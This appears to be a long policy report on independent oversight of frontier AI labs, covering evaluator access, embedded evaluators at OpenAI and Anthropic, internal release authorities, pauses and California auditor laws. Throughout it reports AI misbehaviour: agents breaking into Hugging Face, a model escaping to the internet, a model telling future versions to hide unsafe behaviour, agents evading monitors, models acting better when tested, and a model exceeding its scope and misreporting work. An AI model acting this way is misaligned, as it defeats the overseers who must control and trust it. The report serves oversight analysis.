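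Insurance is much weaker against extreme losses, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save society an expected $500 million but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

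Weil proposes other measures for such cases. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, or the government could cover part of it. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, when the developer can still pay. He argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as tighter containment and closer monitoring, also make catastrophes less likely.

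The last argument is partly right, but an insurer will demand a precaution only if it costs no more than the claims the insurer expects it to prevent. That might justify better monitoring, but probably not delaying a profitable model for six months.

The two proposals could work together. In their Fortune article, Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make AI insurance markets possible. This is plausible because insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on. Weil allows that an insurer could hire an independent firm for the evaluation. Much of his objection would disappear if the insurer, rather than the developer, chose the IVO.

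### Paying with access

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the companies, but it lists no company involvement for several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download many of those models, so METR could test them without the developers granting access.

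The best evidence that access affects what evaluators write comes from the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The report was written by two non-profits, METR, which took no payment for the work, and Redwood Research. They stood by their findings but said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also said that their judgement calls in drafting and editing were shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Readers cannot know how the report would have read without that worry.

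An evaluator does not have to be greedy or timid to soften a report. Suppose that a developer invites an evaluator back each year with probability *p*. The expected number of evaluations, including the current one, is 1/(1 − *p*). If gentle reports keep *p* at 0.9, the evaluator can expect ten evaluations, and if blunt reports lower it to 0.5, only two. A gentle report that does half as much good as a blunt one would then do more good in total, because ten halves are worth five blunt reports. Somebody who cared only about safety would therefore choose to be gentle, and would face the same choice every year. (The probabilities are invented, and the sum ignores the harm done if the public stops believing the reports.)

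A blunt report may not reduce access as much as the example assumes. OpenAI signed its November agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report appeared. But the company was under intense public scrutiny and might have been badly hurt by dropping its best-known critic. A small evaluator that found something embarrassing in a quieter year would have less protection.

Pooled funding would not solve this problem, because a developer could still refuse to admit an evaluator even if the fund paid the evaluator's whole budget. Gujarat's plants could not choose or refuse their auditors. An equivalent for AI would need a law requiring developers to admit an overseer chosen by someone else, or at least a multi-year contract that the developer cannot end because of the overseer's findings.

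Even researchers who use only public products can lose access, because testing a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service, and developers can close accounts for doing so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asks companies to promise not to penalise good-faith research, even when it exposes them to criticism. Such a promise would protect research on released models but would not give anyone access to the unreleased models that developers use internally.

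## Access from inside: resident inspectors and embedded AI evaluators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors of its own choosing at every operating US nuclear plant. Its rules require the owner to give them an office on the site and let them move around as freely as a regular employee. In 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their organizations, on terms the companies negotiated themselves.

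### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC posts at least two resident inspectors to each plant. They live nearby and normally inspect only that plant. A resident typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators which equipment is out of service. Later, the inspector might watch a pump test or check that the valves of an emergency cooling system are in the right position. The plant's staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Workers can talk to an inspector in private, and federal law forbids the owner from punishing them for raising a safety concern. If a resident finds a problem that needs specialist knowledge, such as a cracked weld, the NRC can send experts from a regional office.

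Resident inspectors see the same managers every day and may come to give them the benefit of the doubt. The NRC therefore limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, generally to seven years, and bans inspectors from owning shares in the companies they regulate. Some knowledge is lost at each rotation because the new inspector is less familiar with how the plant usually runs.

The NRC authorised its resident inspector programme in 1977. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, it expanded the programme to at least two inspectors per plant. Their inspections are now part of the wider Reactor Oversight Process. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to revise that process to reduce unnecessary burdens. A revision could leave the residents at their plants but cut what they have to check.

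The resident inspectors' worst known miss was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the reactor's pressure.

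Resident inspectors had worked at Davis-Besse while the hole was growing. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of the air monitors around the reactor so quickly that staff replaced them every day or two instead of about once a month. NRC staff knew of such signs, but nobody connected them to the lid. The residents could go almost anywhere, but the lid is hard to see unless the reactor is shut down for refuelling. The plant's owner had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected and cleaned the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle the resulting criminal case.

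Better inspection would not have fixed everything. In the autumn of 2001 NRC specialists already suspected that Davis-Besse had cracked nozzles, and they drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. In the earlier *d × r × a* model, *d*, the chance of finding the flaw, was too low even with resident inspectors on site, and the agency's hesitation lowered *a*, the chance of acting on a warning.

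### What a test of the finished model misses

AI evaluators have traditionally worked more like an inspector who sees a plant once, shortly before it opens. A developer gives outside evaluators a nearly final version of a model, then releases it. Some evaluators have had less than a week for testing, and others more than 20 working days. These tests can show what the finished model can do, but models can cause harm before they are finished.

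While training a model, developers save copies of it called checkpoints. They also use unreleased models inside the company to write code and run experiments. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone who received only the final model might never have seen those instructions.

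OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure when they ran in the same setup as the public ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide. An outsider who tests the public product could therefore rate a model as safe even though it is dangerous in the company's internal setup. METR examined internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop.

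Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put this awareness at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models, though the gap does not show a clear trend because the models differ. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed the awareness and fell when they strengthened it, so ordinary tests would make such a model look safer than it is.

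Developers can check whether a test works by training a model to misbehave and seeing if the test catches it. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argues that current evidence of this kind only weakly supports companies' claims that their tests are reliable. Anthropic had relied on such a claim when it concluded that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that developed unnoticed.

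Apollo sells evaluations and Hobbhahn is its chief executive, so both have an interest in concluding that evaluators need deeper access. But the notes left by GPT-5.6 Sol and the hundredfold difference between setups came from OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate either.

### From pledge to contract

Outside evaluators began with few rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected its results to influence a release.

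Access grew unevenly after that. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described outside assessments as model evaluations, which could confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Two people found these in three weeks, which is good evidence that working inside a company reveals things that outside tests do not. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities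 that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, which a resident inspector could have gone back to check.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access".

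Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but METR got extensive access sooner. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the other partnerships as still at an early stage.

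Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much more access. Anthropic decides who moves up, which gives evaluators another reason to write gentle reports.

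OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four assessors a different task.

- Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the training and safeguards that are meant to control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It will also test whether OpenAI's monitors can spot misbehaviour.
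- Transluce will examine whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers look inside models while they are being trained.

Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its assignment, although OpenAI and METR agree beforehand on the run, the access and the resources. The scope of the monitoring test was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) described the agreements. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which comes closest to examining whether a bad result changes a decision.

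### Apollo's four claims

The agreement with Apollo is a useful example because the two sides published many of its terms. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
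4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and still doubt that the models are safe. Training might have accidentally rewarded subversion without any test eliciting it. The third claim also depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

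Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20 per cent chance that a model had attempted subversion, and that OpenAI's records contain no attempt. If the monitors catch 90 per cent of attempts, the chance that one happened anyway falls to (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, it is still about 15 per cent. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence once tests have shown that the monitors catch most attempts, which is why METR's separate assessment of them could strengthen Apollo's conclusions.

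To test the claims, Apollo will see relevant code, training data, records of training runs and the rewards the model received. It will also question checkpoints from different stages of training. OpenAI limits this access to agreed models, periods and questions. It can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

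Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, provided the records it receives cover those weeks. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

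### The terms side by side

The following table compares Apollo's terms with those of the summer pilot at OpenAI and METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | METR at Anthropic, announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher each | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | Reuters gave no end date |
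| Systems visible | Internal code and documents | Code, training data, training records and checkpoints for agreed models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Interviews | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Anthropic may require removals in narrowly defined categories |
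| Saying what was withheld | Evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Apollo can explain their effect and list what it could not assess | METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the content |
| Publication | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, and OpenAI can limit the evidence | METR decides, and Anthropic cannot veto |

OpenAI's terms for Apollo are clearly better than those of its summer pilot. That pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public got a summary and couldn't tell what the company had cut. A developer gives up very little secrecy by granting the right to say that something is missing, because this reveals only that a gap exists. It helps readers a lot, because they can discount a conclusion that rests on evidence nobody else can see.

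METR's terms at Anthropic are better still on interviews and publication. Anthropic does not give METR access to the model's architecture, meaning its basic design. Competitors would probably want that secret most, and an evaluator can study a model's behaviour without it. But withholding it could matter if a new architecture made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, because METR would have to infer the change from its effects or rely on Anthropic to mention it.

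Companies have a real reason to restrict publication, because evaluators could take secrets to a rival, perhaps without meaning to, as several of them work with more than one developer. Reuters also reported that the information companies guard most closely can be what shows how risky a model is. Apollo Research has argued that an outside reviewer can resolve this by examining sensitive material and publishing only the conclusion. That works if readers trust the reviewer, but under these agreements the reviewer needs the company's invitation to come back.

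### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which included six days of work in OpenAI's offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

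OpenAI first said that the three fired staffers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

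The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on.

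OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

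Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Employers often keep such cases private for good reasons, but that privacy also protects an employer whose reasons are bad. In their letter, Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

The effect on other employees is harder to see. If OpenAI's account is correct and its rules were clear, careful staff have little to fear. But employees cannot tell from the public accounts what they may share. Somebody who might mention a problem to an evaluator now knows that OpenAI dismissed the man who dealt with METR, and that he says nobody told him what he had done wrong.

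A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 of 100 relevant employees know about a serious problem, and that evaluators interview 15 of the 100, chosen at random. They then have about an 82 per cent chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If only one in five of those who know would mention the problem, the evaluators' chance of hearing about it falls to about 26 per cent. The real arrangement is less favourable than this example, because OpenAI does not choose the approved staff at random.

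Apollo can suggest people to interview. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would therefore be unable to report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. In October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews. US nuclear workers have a right to private interviews with their inspectors.

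### Whether the pilots keep the promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine an "employee" without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

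Her comparison is fair, because Altman chose the word. Slack also matters because messages are more likely than formal documents to show who on the team disagreed and what worried them. An evaluator who can search them might find a problem that nobody thought to put in a report. The objection applies less to METR at Anthropic, although even there the company excludes some systems.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

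Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that the pilots are happening, with credible partners, when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but he also thinks the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge.

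No law obliged OpenAI to admit the four organisations, but it was under a lot of pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats the link to the accord as an admission that politics had forced the company to act. The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A company in that position benefits from inviting evaluators, and may feel less need for them once the pressure fades.

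Because OpenAI acted voluntarily, critics also have reason to hold it to its promise rather than simply be grateful. It could have promised less in September, but it promised employee-like access when the alternative might have been stricter rules, and people may have judged the need for those rules partly by that promise. The pilots deserve credit for going beyond what the law requires, but also criticism for falling short of what Altman said.

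Some experts think even Anthropic's more generous arrangement is too small. Anthropic compared its scheme to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

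He is probably right about the workload, but a small team can still be effective, since a nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors. They work from detailed inspection procedures, can call in specialists, stay for years, and can return to a problem until the owner has fixed it. Apollo's six researchers have to develop their methods as they go, and they leave after four months unless OpenAI extends the pilot.

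## Safety functions inside AI companies and the power to stop a release

METR and Apollo Research can report on what they find inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they cannot stop either company from releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each given some of their own people a role like that of NASA's technical authority. These people judge whether a model is safe enough, then either advise on its release or decide it.

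### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. A model at the "High" threshold would make a known danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

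The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It then sends a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Altman or his delegate appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. He can decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster".

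Suppose the group finds that a new model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and that users can easily get round the model's refusals. The group can recommend a month's delay, but Altman can release the model the next day. NASA's warrant holders had more power, because a programme manager needed their permission for a waiver. Altman's position is closer to that of NASA's Administrator, who went ahead with the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006 over the objections of his chief engineer and his safety chief.

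OpenAI's board can reverse the decision or order a different one. The board works through a Safety and Security Committee. The committee's first members, in May 2024, included Altman and, according to OpenAI's announcement, several of the staff whose work it would examine. That September OpenAI turned it into an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, reported that it could delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and covers safety practices across the company. Its newest member, Paul Christiano, worked on AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

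The committee can therefore halt a release, and it has some expertise of its own. But OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations, so its members may have trouble spotting a weak evaluation that those leaders consider adequate.

OpenAI's rule on marginal risk is similar to NASA's waivers, though it is not a formal waiver. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

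The last condition limits a race to the bottom only among companies that share it. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and a rival scored 60, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 61, and a rival with the same rule could not then lower its own score. A rival without such a rule could drop to 40, and OpenAI could follow it to 41. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. It may not need to invoke the special rule, because the advisory group can already take the risk from other companies' models into account when it makes an ordinary judgement about a release. NASA's programme similarly avoided waivers by putting unfinished work in a document with another name.

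The table compares the group's powers with the duties that the Columbia board wanted an independent authority to have. The ratings are judgements based on the 2025 framework, and OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down.

| Duty on the Columbia board's list | Rating | What the Safety Advisory Group does |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the technical standards | Partly met | Approves the accounts of how models could cause severe harm, but only recommends changes to the framework |
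| Be the only body that can waive them | Not met | Advises the chief executive, who can accept the risk |
| Study trends and risks at every level | Partly met | Reviews research on emerging dangers and recommends long-term investments |
| Own the records of failures and hazards | Not published | OpenAI promises to track reported violations but does not name who keeps the records |
| Analyse how hazards combine | Partly met | Reviews a report that matches each route to harm with safeguards |
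| Decide what counts as an anomaly | Partly met | Rules on thresholds and on which models the framework covers, but has no stated role in classifying incidents |
| Verify readiness independently | Partly met | Assesses each covered release, though the chief executive appoints its members |
| Approve terms for recertification | Partly met | Reviews major changes to released models, then makes a recommendation |

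OpenAI's group also lacks the separate funding and the independence from schedule and cost concerns that the Columbia board wanted, because the chief executive controls the money for safety work and the group's members have other jobs in the company.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gave the corresponding role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's safety policy. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to release it. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust's founding rules let it choose a majority of the company's directors. The officer was less independent than the trustees, because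 in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who had a large part in developing the models he judged.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The new one requires risk reports that assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to what already exists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk.

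This is a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's, because people outside management must agree before the company uses a rival's carelessness as a reason to proceed. But the requirement applies only if someone decides that the argument rests on marginal risk. Managers who expected the trustees to refuse could avoid it by arguing instead that the overall risk was low.

A Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, according to Google (2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that no model can be released broadly until an internal body has approved its safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ConductAtlas's summary mentions no exceptions or waivers. An internal body that approves releases has more formal power than one that advises a chief executive.

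Google also has a council on artificial general intelligence that includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google describes the council as complementing the launch forums, a weaker role than having the right to overrule them. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a governance section to its safety framework. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and argues that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

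### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most capable models several times in August and September 2026.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

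OpenAI then required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its strongest models, which took roughly 20 per cent more computing. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and four days later, in *Path to Astra*, declared Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update its 2025 framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it and judged Astra against the old version. A company that can revise its standard while a model is waiting has an obvious temptation to loosen it, but in this case the monitoring rules became stricter.

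The September pause was broader. On the 20th, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of an OpenAI post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI therefore set the condition for restarting and judged whether it was met.

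On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and not giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

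OpenAI's own leaders made all of these decisions, and none of the accounts mentions an outsider with a vote or an order from the board committee. The company did face outside pressure. The Wall Street Journal first reported the shelving, and OpenAI confirmed it the day before AI executives met President Trump and signed the White House accord, which calls for stronger internal controls at companies.

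The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence about whether its safety staff can win an argument with its chief executive, because the accounts do not report that Altman wanted to proceed. Paying customers would also dislike the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that the advisory group thought could help terrorists.

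### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the rules then in force, the board had to consult the trust before approving such a change, but no regulator or other outside body had a vote.

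The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead, and would lose the revenue and models it uses for safety research. This is a serious argument, and a pledge that managers do not intend to keep would mislead the public.

The new condition is nevertheless much weaker than it sounds. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each wants to pause and would do so if the other two did. None has a significant lead, so none pauses under this rule. A company with a significant lead might pause, but competitors are usually close behind in a market where companies release new models every few months. An agreement between the companies, or a law that applied to all of them, could solve this problem.

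The old pledge also helped people inside Anthropic. An engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a written rule and ask why the company was breaking it. Under the new policy, the engineer must also show that Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause, which is much harder for a safety specialist to establish because it depends on what rivals are doing.

### Speed, knowledge and the chief executive

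An authority inside a company can act much faster than a regulator. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant ran for months after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks there in 2001, whereas, according to IT之家, OpenAI's new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring introduced in August is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If both work as intended, more than 98 per cent of the longest delay comes before the order, so faster detection would help far more than a faster switch.

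Insiders also know where to look for problems. The September breach occurred in a private training run that no regulator was watching. The chief executive could impose a 20 per cent computing overhead at once, whereas objections to the cost of collecting more accident data had stopped the US offshore regulator from doing so. But inside knowledge did not prevent the July break-in, because OpenAI had misjudged the model and left it unmonitored.

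The main objection to giving a company's own safety staff the power to stop a release is that the chief executive can overrule or reorganise them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, its published rules would not have stopped it from disbanding the team.

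OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October raises the same concern. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped to lead its work on safety cases. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the board committee and the advisory group, that until the dismissals staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They also noted that 394 employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development. Because the three have a grievance against OpenAI, their account is fairly strong evidence that its culture had been open. Their claim that colleagues are now afraid is harder to check. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit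 alleges a culture that puts growth before safety, but the state has yet to prove this in court.

The board committee is the main protection against a chief executive who overrules good advice, but it works only if it hears about the dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chief executive accepts 70 per cent of the advisory group's objections. If the committee learns of half the rest and reverses half of those decisions, it reinstates 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent of all objections. If it learned of every overruled objection in time to act, and still reversed half, it would reinstate 15 per cent. OpenAI's framework gives the committee the right to ask for reports but does not require the chief executive to notify it before overruling the advisory group. Requiring notice would not slow OpenAI in an emergency, since stopping a model would still need nobody's permission.

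## Laws and voluntary agreements on independent AI oversight

Neither OpenAI's safety advisers nor the outside evaluators working there can block a release. The European Union has passed a law that gives that power to somebody the developer does not employ, and California's governor has proposed another. Most American laws so far do less, either requiring developers to publish their safety plans or setting rules for the auditors that developers hire.

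### California's registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state. SB 813 lets those with proven expertise apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation (IVO). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee names Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman runs, as the sponsor of SB 813.

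Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as an IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and whether the companies it assesses have any control over it. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status over problems such as a conflict of interest or false statements in an audit report.

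The developer chooses and pays the IVO, which may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not accept payment that depends on its findings.

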